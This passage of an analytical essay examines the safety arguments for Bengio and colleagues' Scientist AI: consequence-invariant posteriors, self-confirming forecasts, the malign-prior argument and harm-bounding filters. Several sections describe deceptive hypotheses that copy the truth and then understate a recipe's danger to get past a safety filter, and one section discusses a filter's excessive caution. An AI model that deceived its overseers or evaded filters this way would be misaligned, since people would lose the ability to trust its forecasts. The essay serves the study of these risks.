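where U gives each outcome a value and "do" means that someone sets the published figure to q. A hotel owner with empty rooms inland and a shopkeeper beside the levee have different U's, so they would publish different figures. The posterior's formula contains no U.

The 2026 paper adds that the posterior has no separate reporting policy. A person can believe 0.5 and say 0.9, but the posterior's answer is its probability, so no later step can adjust it. The posterior also gains nothing from settling the question. A system that aimed for accurate forecasts in future years might recommend letting the river rise to see which theory was right, but Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a predictor that follows the posterior just averages over the two theories.

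LawZero says a system cares about consequences if the consequences of its outputs influence those outputs in some way. Read literally, this very broad definition would include the posterior, because the right answer to "How likely is the bank to fail if the newspaper publishes 80%?" depends on what publishing 80% would do. However, the hotel owner compares possible answers by their effects and picks one, while applying Bayes' rule involves no such comparison.

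This informal case also assumes that Bayes' rule gives exactly one answer. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x),

so if the premise x has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer is as good as any other. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden process could exploit this freedom to influence events. They would have the safety filter refuse questions whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable. This limits the usefulness of asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. If the data already establish that somebody reads every answer, that premise contradicts them, and the posterior for it is undefined.

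### Shuffling the future

A formula can favor an outcome even if it contains no U. The rule "Always answer 0.9" mentions no goals, but it would keep the town at home every spring. The 2026 paper therefore defines neutrality by whether the answers themselves stay the same when equally probable futures are swapped.

In the paper, a world is a complete description of how things might go, past and future. A shuffle, written σ, is a reversible map from worlds to worlds that meets two conditions.

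- It preserves the prior, so any set of worlds has the same prior probability as the set it turns into.
- It fixes the past. A world and its replacement agree about the training data, about anything that could have caused those data, and about the laws of cause and effect.

These shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense, because undoing one, or doing two in a row, gives another shuffle of the same kind. Each also translates statements. If σ swaps the worlds where the north bank floods with those where the south bank floods, it turns "the north bank will flood" into "the south bank will flood". A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

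Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle σ and every question the predictor covers.

Suppose exactly one of two banks will flood and, given the past, each is equally likely to flood. A predictor that answers 0.4 for the north bank and 0.6 for the south fails the test, because it favours the south when nothing in the prior or the past distinguishes the two. Its answers will lead the town to put its sandbags on the south bank.

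The test also applies when the probabilities are uneven. If the north bank has a 2/3 chance of flooding and the south bank 1/3, we can't swap all the northern floods with the southern ones because their probabilities differ. But we can split the northern floods into two parts of probability 1/3 each, for instance by some detail of the weather, and swap either part with the southern floods. An invariant predictor must then assign all three parts the same probability. If its probabilities are additive and sum to 1, it must assign 2/3 to the north.

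### Why the posterior passes

Proposition 5.3 of the 2026 paper states that the posterior is consequence-invariant. Let P₀ be the prior, D the training data and Pₙ the posterior. The proof starts from the posterior's answer to the shuffled question:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy | σx, D).

The data belong to the past, which σ fixes, so D and σD are the same event. Replacing D with σD and writing the conditional probability as a ratio gives

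P₀(σy and σx and σD) / P₀(σx and σD).

The top is now the prior probability of a shuffled event, namely "y and x and D" after σ has acted on it. The bottom is the prior probability of "x and D" after the same shuffle. Since σ preserves the prior, removing it changes neither number, and the ratio equals

P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x).

The posterior therefore gives the original and the shuffled question the same answer.

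The proof works for any amount of data, which supports Bengio's claim about finite datasets. It also works for any prior, including a bad one. Suppose a prior gives the north bank a 90% chance of flooding for no good reason, and the records have no bearing on whether it will flood. The posterior is then also 90%, the town puts its sandbags on the north bank, and the proposition still holds. It shows that conditioning on data adds no bias, but a bias already in the prior carries over into the posterior.

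Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. They ask for a broad prior that favors theories with short descriptions, and separately assume that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer events. Those assumptions are reasonable for a careful developer. But how short a theory's description is depends on the language used to write it, and the proposition doesn't help a developer choose that language.

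### A walk that follows its forecast

A random walk whose steps depend on the predictor's published forecasts shows how much a predictor can steer outcomes under consequence invariance. Suppose a token starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step up or down. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability that the token will move up. The actual chance of a step up equals this forecast, except that it never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-confirming, so the predictor can choose any of them and be right about the chance.

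Here are three possible predictors.

| Token's position | Even | Pull toward 0 | Pull toward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The third predictor switches to 1/2 at position 5 and to 1/4 above it.

One shuffle, the mirror, swaps up with down and each position z with −z. Because forecasts drive the walk, the mirror must also replace a forecast of q at z with one of 1 − q at −z. The starting point stays at 0, so the mirror leaves the past unchanged. If the prior has the same symmetry, the mirror is a permitted shuffle, and an invariant predictor must give a step up from z the same probability as a step down from −z. If the predictor's probabilities for "up" and "down" sum to one, its forecasts at z and −z must also sum to one.

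The pull toward 5 breaks this rule, since its forecasts at 2 and −2 add up to 3/2. A pull toward any other point except 0 also breaks it. The pull toward 0 and the even forecasts both satisfy the rule at every position, but they affect the token very differently.

In the long run, the token crosses from 0 to 1 as often as it crosses back. Let s be the share of time it spends at 0 under the pull toward 0. It leaves 0 upward half the time and leaves 1 downward three quarters of the time, so

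s × 1/2 = (share at 1) × 3/4,

and the share at 1 is 2s/3. Each position farther out gets a third of the share of the one before it, so all the positive positions together get s, and so do the negative ones. The total is 3s, which makes s equal to 1/3. The share of time within one step of 0 is

1/3 + 2/9 + 2/9 = 7/9,

or about 78%. With even forecasts, the chance of finding the token that close to 0 after 10,000 steps is below 2%.

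The pull also corrects for interference. If someone moves the token 100 steps away, it drifts back at half a step per move and returns in about 200 moves. Nudging it up one step after every fourth move slows the return but can't prevent it, though a nudge after every move drives the token away for good. This is robust goal achievement in the talk's sense, because the token reaches a small target from many starting points despite a weak opponent. The amount of agency is modest, but more than a thermostat would need.

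### When the pull toward 0 passes every shuffle

A predictor has to be invariant under every permitted shuffle, not only the mirror. Suppose that, given the past, a step up from position 1 is exactly as likely as a step down. Then another permitted shuffle swaps only the futures that follow those two steps. An invariant predictor whose probabilities add up must therefore give each step probability 1/2, so it can't favour the step toward 0.

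The predictor that pulls toward 0 passes if the past makes the pull itself probable. Suppose an earlier system published exactly these forecasts for years, and the records make it certain that the new system's forecasts will follow the same pattern. At position 1, the posterior then assigns probability 1 to a published forecast of 1/4, which makes the chance of a step up 1/4. The posterior's own answer is therefore 1/4, the same forecast it expected to be published. The predictor that pulls toward 0 is now the exact posterior, so by Proposition 5.3 it passes every shuffle.

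The same would be true of the pull toward 5 if the earlier system had pulled toward 5. The two sides of 0 would then not be equally probable, so the mirror would not be a permitted shuffle. The proposition therefore rules out only the steering that the prior and the past don't already make probable, whatever point it is toward.

One can still distinguish this posterior from a predictor that wants the token at 0. Suppose someone reverses the rule, so that the chance of a step up is 1 minus the forecast, and the predictor has this information. A predictor that wanted the token at 0 would reverse its forecasts too. From position 1 it would publish 3/4, which is false because the chance of a step up would then be 1/4. An honest predictor would publish 1/2 everywhere, since that is the only self-confirming forecast under the reversed rule, and the token would wander off. The posterior therefore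 keeps the token near 0 despite pushes, but not if the way forecasts affect the world changes.

### Choosing the forecast to publish

In the LawZero design, the posterior only gives the probability of a step up for each figure the system might publish, and the surrounding code picks the figure. None of these probabilities favors a position on the line.

Where the token goes then depends on the code's rule for choosing a forecast, even though the posterior is the same under either rule considered here. If the code picks the least committal forecast about the future, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, it will publish 1/2 every time, and nothing will steer the token. If it picks the forecast with the lowest expected log loss, 1/4 and 3/4 tie at 0.81 bits, while 1/2 has an expected loss of 1 bit. A programmer who breaks ties in favor of the larger number, perhaps without thinking about it,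 will send the token upward without limit.

Bengio and colleagues include swaps of equally probable self-confirming answers among their shuffles, so an invariant predictor can't favour one over another. The surrounding code, including any tie-breaking rule, doesn't have to pass this invariance test. That is sensible, because people can read a tie-breaking rule much more easily than a network's weights. But showing that the posterior is neutral doesn't show that the published forecasts are.

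### Answers the shuffles cannot reach

Every shuffle leaves the past unchanged, so none affects a statement whose truth the past already determines. Suppose the levee has a hidden crack that makes it certain to fail next spring. Whether the crack exists is a fact about the past, even if no record mentions it, so a predictor could put the chance of a crack at 1% or 99% without violating invariance. The definition also treats laws of nature, including those of chemistry, as part of the past, so the past determines whether a certain recipe yields a toxin. A predictor could call every such recipe harmless and still pass the test on these questions.

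The posterior doesn't have this freedom, since the prior and the data also determine its answer about the recipe. That answer is reliable because it comes from the posterior, and invariance doesn't make it more so. For a predictor that only approximates the posterior, the test would miss many dangerous errors.

Bengio and colleagues note that a constant predictor also passes. A predictor that answers 3/4 to every question gives a question and its shuffled version the same answer. On the random walk, it gives both "up" and "down" a probability of 3/4, which is incoherent. If people publish only its answer about "up", the token moves up three times out of four and ends about 50 steps higher after 100 moves. With even forecasts, the token would get that far only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

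The constant predictor is less of an agent than the pull toward 0, because it doesn't correct for interference. If someone moves the token down 20 steps, the token ends up about 20 steps lower than it otherwise would have. Still, the predictor has a large and consistent effect on events and passes the test perfectly. The mirror argument excludes it only if we also require the probabilities of "up" and "down" to add up to one, as the posterior's always do.

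### In which senses the posterior is not an agent

The posterior is agentic under some of the definitions of agency but not others. Most of these classifications are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition of agency | Is the exact posterior an agent? |
|---|---|
| Preferring one future to another, all else equal | No, if "equal" means equally probable given the prior and the past |
| Robust goal achievement | Usually not, but it can be when its answers affect what they forecast |
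| Maximum-entropy measure | It scores zero for anything its answers cannot affect, but can score above zero on the walk |
| Response to changed consequences | Not for keeping the token at 0, but arguably for accuracy |
| Agent as the best explanation | Yes, if accuracy counts as a goal |
| Some permissible interpretation | Yes, like every other system |
| Inner structure | The question applies only to a program that computes it |

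Proposition 5.3 supports the sense in the first row, which closely matches the 2025 plan's definition of goal-directedness. A system without goal-directedness would lack one of that plan's three components of agency, however much it knew.

Accuracy counts as a goal in the fifth row because the posterior has the best possible expected log loss under its own probabilities. An observer could describe the posterior completely as a system whose goal is to score well on questions about a fixed set of records. This goal is harmless because the score concerns only the records, which no answer can change.

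Robust goal achievement is the difficult case. The talk identifies agents by what they reliably bring about, but the proof shows only that the posterior has no preference between equally probable futures. In the random walk, a posterior with no such preference can still keep a token near 0. The same circular relationship between forecast and outcome could form around something that matters more, such as a long-trusted forecast of a currency's value.

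This effect can occur only if a forecast influences what it predicts and the past makes one self-confirming pattern more probable than the others. Most questions, such as whether a recipe yields a toxin, don't meet the first condition. When both conditions hold, the only protections are the rule for choosing what to publish and the safety filter. Proposition 5.3 doesn't cover these cases, so the 2026 paper's assumption that the filtered posterior is safe over the whole period of use has to cover them.

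## Agents among the hypotheses of the posterior

The exact posterior does not favor one equally probable future over another, but each probability it gives is an average over hypotheses, and a hypothesis can contain agents. If a hypothesis describes a world full of reasoners, and its predictions depend on what those reasoners do, their aims could affect the published forecast even when Bayes' rule is applied correctly.

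The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this worry in a 2016 post about the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. This prior gives every possible computer program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that print it. To forecast the next bit after 0101, one compares the total for 01010 with the total for 01011.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains Christiano's argument in detail and answers several objections. "Malign" means that agents inside the programs can steer the forecasts toward their own goals. The argument matters for Scientist AI because the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also treats hypotheses as programs of unrestricted length and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight.

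### Copying the truth until a chosen moment

The simplest deceptive hypothesis needs no simulated reasoners. Let T be the true hypothesis, and let C be a copy of T that gives the same forecasts until a chosen moment and then understates the danger of a certain recipe. Describing C takes all the bits that describe T, plus, say, 20 more to specify the moment and the false answer. The prior odds of C against T are then 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

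Until the chosen moment, C and T assign the same probability to the data, so Bayes' rule leaves these odds at one in a million, whether there are a thousand records or a trillion.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a more realistic pair of theories. One predicts whether harm occurs, and the other predicts whether someone records it as having occurred. As long as the recording is accurate, no observation can distinguish the two, so their odds stay at the prior odds, which may not favor the theory about actual harm.

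Evidence can count against C once C departs from T, but it may come too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They can act on the forecast immediately but can't check it until the year is over.

Still, odds of one in a million also limit the damage, since C can move the posterior's forecast by at most about a millionth. Suppose the chance of harm from releasing an answer is 30% under T and 1% under C, and the chance if nobody releases anything is 1% under both. The table also includes false hypotheses that match T's record and have shorter descriptions.

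| Length of the false hypothesis compared with T | Its posterior weight | Posterior chance of harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | 0.0001% | 30.0% |
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 26.8% |
| Equal | 50% | 15.5% |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 4.2% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 1.03% |

If the safety filter withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5, it will release this one only if the false hypothesis is at least 5.5 bits shorter than T. A program that consists of T plus an exception is always longer than T. A thousand such programs, each 20 bits longer than T and departing from it at a different time, would together have only a tenth of a percent of T's weight. To dominate the posterior, a false hypothesis must produce the same data with a shorter program than T.

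### A shorter route through another world

Xu illustrates the idea of a shorter route with an invented programming language that is the same as Python, except that every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Python has a command that runs any text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type that command with each character repeated ten times, then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our data might work by running something quite different from a description of our world.

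Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes far more computing, but the program may be shorter, because the universe's initial conditions may be simpler to describe than the state of the Earth today. The universal prior ignores running time, so the extra computing doesn't count against this program. A program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

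Christiano's argument relies on that last possibility, and it has four premises.

1. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings discover that their world has simple laws, and infer that someone elsewhere may be using a program like theirs to make predictions.
3. They arrange for some part of their world to match the data that those users are likely to see, which gives their program a high posterior weight.
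4. When a decision matters enough, they make the forecast false in a way that serves their aims.

For the first premise, Xu estimates the length of a program based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. The rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. A starting pattern in an eight-by-eight box takes 8 bytes, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes about 2 bytes. The smallest total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

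The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. The evidence is a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, both very far from intelligent life. An eight-by-eight box allows about 2 × 10¹⁹ patterns, and nobody knows whether any of them would produce a reasoner. A larger box might be necessary, but even a few thousand bytes would be little compared with the information in a realistic dataset.

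### The discount for predicting only what matters

The reasoners need more than a short description of their world, because their program must also compete with T at predicting our data. Christiano argues that they have an advantage because they don't have to predict well in every possible world. They gain nothing from influencing a world where nobody uses the prior, so they can concentrate on users who are making important decisions and whose version of the prior favors their program.

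Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases would save the reasoners between 30 and 40 bits. Suppose that, without this saving, the route through their world takes 20 bits more than T. With it, the route takes 10 to 20 bits fewer than T, so the odds in its favor are between a thousand and a million to one. According to the table, the filter would then release the dangerous answer.

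These numbers are guesses, and a change of 20 bits in any of them could reverse the result. The argument therefore shows how a posterior could become malign without proving that it would. Xu treats the argument as closer to a claim that at least one suitable world exists, since a single simple one might be enough.

C must be longer than a program that only predicts well, because its description includes when it starts to deceive. The program for a simulated world needs no such instruction, because its inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves. But the less likely they are to adopt it naturally, the less combined weight the deceptive programs have. If one suitable world in a thousand produces beings who try it, that weight falls by about 10 bits.

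Civilizations might want different things, but their influence is unlikely to cancel out enough to give much protection, because weights fall quickly with program length. A civilization whose program is 10 bits shorter than its rivals' has about a thousand times the weight of each.

### Could the inhabitants control the output?

The second and third premises have drawn more specific objections. A program has separate instructions for running its world and for printing its output, and the world's inhabitants cannot see what it prints. For every program that prints a 1 in some state, an equally short program runs the same world and prints a 0 in that state. If a small machine has 80 printing instructions with three options each, the inhabitants face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸. Guessing the right one by chance would carry a penalty of 127 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits saved.

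Defenders of the argument reply that the inhabitants could send signals through many simple channels at once and wouldn't need to identify every instruction. They also point out that T has a similar problem, because nearly all ways of reading bits out of our universe miss the particular camera or keyboard that produced the data. The relevant comparison is between the number of instructions that would pick up a signal built to be found and the number that would pick up one ordinary sensor. Defenders think the first number is far larger, but nobody has counted either.

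The fourth premise raises a problem of motive, because inhabitants who believe that someone is running their world as a predictor have a reason to keep the forecasts accurate. A false one could lead the users to stop running it. Defenders answer that a civilization need only make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which adds a penalty of less than 7 bits. But reasoners don't normally carry out 1% of the plans they consider bad. If the attempt is a bad plan, a program whose inhabitants make it anyway needs extra instructions to produce that behavior, which adds bits to the program's length.

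A program without any agents might also save the 30 to 40 bits. It could take the universal prior, keep only the worlds in which someone uses that prior for an important decision, and forecast from those. It would compete with the simulated civilizations but contain nobody with a reason to deceive. Nobody has written either kind of program, so their lengths are disputed. Defenders doubt that the one without agents would be short enough, because describing the prior in its own language may take more bits than describing a simple inhabited world. Critics reply that the inhabitants would have to build computers out of their world's physics to do the same calculation, which would add similar overhead.

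### Predictors that people could build

Xu suggests that the problem may be irrelevant in practice because nobody can compute the universal prior. A reviewer disagrees in a comment beneath the essay, arguing that any sufficiently powerful predictor is at risk if it gives more weight to simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs.

The review illustrates the point with a story about a being of great intelligence that wakes in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. The being soon understands that world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the summoned being and not, say, a milkmaid in a nearby village. The hypothesis that someone is simulating the world from the being's point of view would explain this, so the being accepts it and starts serving the supposed simulators instead of the wizards.

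T needs bits to describe both the world and the place in it where the predictor's data come from. A hypothesis about simulators who care about exactly those data may be able to skip the second part. Labeled records, like those LawZero wants to use, probably reduce T's disadvantage, because each claim carries its source and date. They don't remove it completely, since the model in the 2026 paper also has to account for which statements end up in the dataset.

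Another defense is to penalize slow programs. The speed prior penalizes each program by the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. If simulating a civilization took 10³⁰ steps and an ordinary forecast took 10¹², the simulation's penalty would be about 60 bits larger, which is more than the whole saving. Xu reports the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's reply that a fast program can work by searching for another program. The program it finds need not be fast, so the penalty still leaves some room for an agent.

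A more recent objection is that users may be able to run only an approximation of the prior. The civilizations inside the prior would then have to predict what the approximation will do. But the approximation contains only rough versions of those civilizations, which would have to reason about a still rougher prior, and so on. Unless this sequence converges, we can infer little about the approximation from arguments about the ideal prior. The objection undermines confident claims that a practical predictor would be malign, but it does not show that one would be safe.

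To make a predictor ignore every hypothesis in which it is part of a simulation, its designers would first have to recognize these hypotheses, and no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does. Xu describes a less direct approach, in which the designers use very precise historical data to choose the prior's programming language at random. Civilizations that could not predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by concentrating on favorable versions of the prior. This assumes that they can't simulate our history in enough detail to predict the choice and that different civilizations can't coordinate.

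### Acting where the leading hypotheses agree

Other defenses allow for deceptive hypotheses in the posterior but limit the effect any one of them can have. In 2022, Michael Cohen and co-authors proposed such a method for an AI that imitates a human demonstrator. The AI keeps a set of leading hypotheses about what the human would do, acts only to the extent that they agree, and otherwise asks the human.

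Suppose three leading hypotheses forecast what an engineer will do with a valve.

| Hypothesis | Open the valve | Keep it closed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Lowest value | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The AI takes each action with the lowest probability in that action's column. It therefore opens the valve 1% of the time, keeps it closed 30% of the time, and asks the engineer the remaining 69% of the time. If the third hypothesis is true, the other two cannot make the AI open the valve more often than the engineer would. Each question also produces new data, which lower the weight of any hypothesis that predicted the engineer's choice badly.

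This protection requires the true hypothesis to be in the leading set. It also requires several hypotheses to compare, but ordinary training produces only one network. Engineers could train several networks from different random starting points, but these networks tend to make similar errors, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among all the leading hypotheses of a real posterior.

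### A bound on the probability of harm

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues adapt the same idea to a filter that blocks dangerous actions. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates could hide a danger that only the correct member sees. Taking the highest estimate would be safe, but a member with an absurd theory could veto everything, so Bengio and colleagues consider only theories that remain plausible.

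To find these, one ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm given by any listed theory,

at every time and for every action under consideration.

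The proof relies on the fact that the true theory rarely loses much weight. Because the data come from that theory, the inverse of its posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is therefore at most δ. For example, there is at most a 1% chance that it ever falls below a hundredth of the prior.

Using the highest estimate works in a case where averaging fails. Suppose a deceptive hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than T, so that T has only a millionth of the weight. The average estimate of the chance of harm is then 1%, and the filter releases the answer. With α set to 10⁻⁹, T stays on the list, and the deceptive hypothesis cannot lower the highest estimate by understating harm. That estimate is therefore at least 30%, and the filter withholds the answer.

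The drawback is excessive caution. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰, and a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 10⁻³². Theories with almost no plausibility would then stay on the list, and any of them could block an action by predicting disaster. Deceptive agents could also exploit this by exaggerating the danger of an answer they wanted the filter to suppress. The paper lists controlling this overcaution as an open problem.

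Its experiment shows the tradeoff on a small scale. An agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten levers with unknown rewards, which followed one of 1,024 possible rules. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a very low α, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the filter performed much like one that used the ordinary posterior average. But none of the rules was deceptive, so the experiment did not test the situation in which the bound should help most.

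Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The bound uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance. The result does not specify how much data is enough. It also excludes hypotheses like C by assumption, because each theory in this setting is a single fixed distribution and cannot switch at a chosen moment.

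### Does the guarantee assume its conclusion?

Both bounds require the true theory to be among those considered and to have a prior probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong rejected, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. Knowing that the theories considered include an adequate theory of the world would require the kind of check on the system's understanding that the guarantee was supposed to replace.

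The theorem derives a usable limit on harm from the assumption that the truth is somewhere among countless theories. That is a much weaker assumption than knowing which theory is true, so "circular" is too strong. But the practical complaint is fair. The 2024 paper offers no way to verify the assumption for an AI that answers questions about the whole world, and it lists the need for a single theory that models everything correctly among its open problems.

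The draft also states that nothing remains of the guarantee if the assumption fails. This is almost right, but with independent observations, the posterior still converges on whichever available theories are closest to the truth in average predictive accuracy. Such a theory may be badly wrong about rare disasters. If a disaster has a daily chance of one in 10,000, a theory that puts it at one in a million loses only about 0.0005 bits of accuracy per day, which a slightly better weather forecast could offset.

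A wider range of theories is more likely to include the true one. The 2026 paper allows hypotheses in natural language, mathematics and code of any length, so every known scientific model should fit. But a range this wide also includes programs that simulate deceptive civilizations, and it leaves most theories, including the true one, with very small prior probabilities. This requires a smaller α, which makes the cautious filter less useful.

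### Predicting the harm that a malicious agent would do

Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that an honest posterior represents uncertainty about harmful mechanisms, which the safety filter can take into account. On this view, a posterior that gives weight to a malicious agent should also predict the harm that agent would do.

That works when the agent is part of the world that the hypothesis describes. Suppose the posterior gives a 5% chance that a saboteur reads the predictor's answers. Releasing a certain answer leads to harm with probability 60% if the saboteur exists and 1% if not. The overall probability of harm is then about 4% if the answer is released, compared with 1% if it isn't. Releasing the answer therefore raises the log-odds of harm by 1.4, so a filter that limits this increase to 0.5 withholds it.

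The reply is much weaker when the agent controls what the hypothesis predicts. A simulated civilization that wanted people to release a dangerous answer would also make its program predict that the answer was harmless. The posterior's answers about harm would then be as deceptive as its answers about chemistry. Only the other hypotheses in the average could reveal the danger, and their influence depends on their weight.

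The paper gives two further reasons to expect such programs to have little weight. It suggests that few mechanisms in a broad prior have the coordinated structure needed for a harm that is difficult to cause. But the malign prior argument concerns the weight of these programs rather than their number, and one short program can outweigh an enormous number of long ones. The paper also requires every mechanism that governs future events to have governed some past event. This rules out a hypothesis that introduces a new mechanism at the moment of deception, but not one whose mechanism always contained an exception for circumstances that no record has yet covered.

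Bengio and colleagues also apply their rarity argument to predictors that give a hidden malicious agent more weight than the posterior does. But if the exact posterior itself gives the agent that much weight, then doing so is not an error and the argument does not apply. More accurate training would then bring the predictor closer to the agent's answers. They rule this out by assuming that the exact posterior is safe when used with their filter.

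## Whether training can produce a goal-directed predictor on the way to the posterior

Even if the exact posterior is safe, nobody will ever deploy it, because training stops after a finite number of steps and leaves a network with a loss above zero. A great many predictors have that same loss, so whether the trained network has a goal depends on which of them training tends to reach.

Bengio and colleagues respond with a rule about what training may reward and a theorem that limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. The theorem depends on an assumption about training, and the most serious objection to Scientist AI is to that assumption.

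### What training may not reward

Under a rule called consequence-invariant training, developers fix the data before the run begins. The loss and the methods for updating the weights and choosing which checkpoint (saved version) to keep must not depend on the effects of the predictor's answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The predictor can still learn to forecast effects. Forecasting a flood wrongly raises its loss, but helping to cause one does not.

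Developers could easily break the rule when they choose a checkpoint, because forecasters are normally judged by comparing their forecasts with events. At the weaker bank, publishing a 20% chance of failure keeps depositors calm and publishing 99% starts a panic, so each figure is correct if published. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints in two towns with such banks, and one publishes 20% while the other publishes 99%. The 99% forecast has the lower expected log loss, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the better record will probably keep the one that starts bank runs, whether or not it contains a plan to start them.

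If people later observe the effects of the answers, they may add those observations as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a later training run. This removes the feedback within one run. Some feedback could remain between runs, since a company still decides which designs to develop further and will probably drop those whose forecasts did badly.

The paper also states the rule formally. Let σ be a shuffle, which swaps equally probable futures and leaves the past alone, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled version. The formal rule requires the loss of σQ to equal the loss of Q, and it requires

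Pr(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = Pr(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where Qₜ is the predictor after step t. A loss that rewarded floods on the north bank would break the rule, because swapping the banks would change the score. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal rule is hard to check from a network's behavior, and that its exact relationship to the informal one needs more study.

The formal rule restricts which goals training can favor, but it doesn't rule out goals. Suppose training always produced a predictor that steered floods toward either the north or the south bank, and the random initial weights made each equally likely. The process could satisfy the rule even though every predictor it produced had a goal.

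If the initial distribution is also symmetric, and shuffles turn one goal into k mutually exclusive goals, training can produce each with probability at most 1/k. This still gives some protection against any particular goal, but little against a harm that serves many goals. For example, a predictor might benefit from weaker human oversight whichever bank its goal was to flood.

### A bound made of two factors

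The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands and uses R_shell, the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization. It adds a second number, C_bad, which limits how much training can raise that share. For every band B and every step t,

share of B that is dangerous at step t ≤ C_bad × share of B that is dangerous at initialization.

This increase is called enrichment. Theorem 5.26 then states that, at every step t,

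Pr(Qₜ is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Each predictor lies in exactly one band, so

Pr(Qₜ is dangerous) = Σ_B Pr(Qₜ is dangerous | Qₜ is in B) × Pr(Qₜ is in B).

By the definition of C_bad, the conditional probability in each term is at most C_bad times the band's initial dangerous share, which is at most R_shell. Each conditional probability is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Since the probabilities of the bands sum to 1, the sum of the terms is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

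If R_shell is 10⁻¹⁸, C_bad must reach 10¹² before the bound rises to one in a million. Training can move the predictor from a high-loss band to a low-loss one without affecting the bound, which holds for any distribution over the bands. Training enriches for dangerous predictors only if it favors them over others with similar loss.

The theorem follows by algebra from an assumed bound on C_bad. It would hold even for a training process designed to produce dangerous predictors, but such a process would have a C_bad of at least 1/R_shell, so the bound would be 1 or more and would guarantee nothing. The paper requires C_bad to be finite, which is automatic when there are finitely many bands, because the paper also assumes that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. The safety case needs C_bad to be small compared with 1/R_shell, and nobody can compute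 C_bad for a real network either.

The bound also applies to each step separately, so if a developer saves 100 checkpoints and picks one by its score on the fixed data, the chance that the chosen one is dangerous could be up to 100 times the bound.

The appendix has a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior, so its filtered answers should approach those of the filtered posterior, which the paper assumes to be safe. The result doesn't specify how much computing power is enough, or how dangerous a network might be with less. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that his mathematical conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a large C_bad would remove the guarantee but wouldn't show that training produces dangerous predictors.

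### Enrichment by accident

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the loss depends on harm. They compare a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if it has some signal that it is getting closer. Training responds to gradients, the curvature of the loss and the remaining errors. It would favor dangerous predictors only if these features happened to contain information about which predictors are dangerous.

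The appendix measures this as the largest factor by which knowing such features could multiply the chance that a predictor in a given band is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this factor to grow no faster than the number of independent errors the harm requires. That may not be enough, because the exponent that makes dangerous predictors rare may grow no faster than that number either.

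The remaining errors are the most obvious source of accidental information, because networks learn some questions much later than others. In the example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, suppose training has reduced the errors to 20, and the harm requires wrong answers to ten particular questions. If those ten are among the hardest to learn, the remaining errors will tend to fall on them.

| Where the 20 remaining errors can fall | Share with all ten harmful errors | Enrichment |
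|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 questions | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 |
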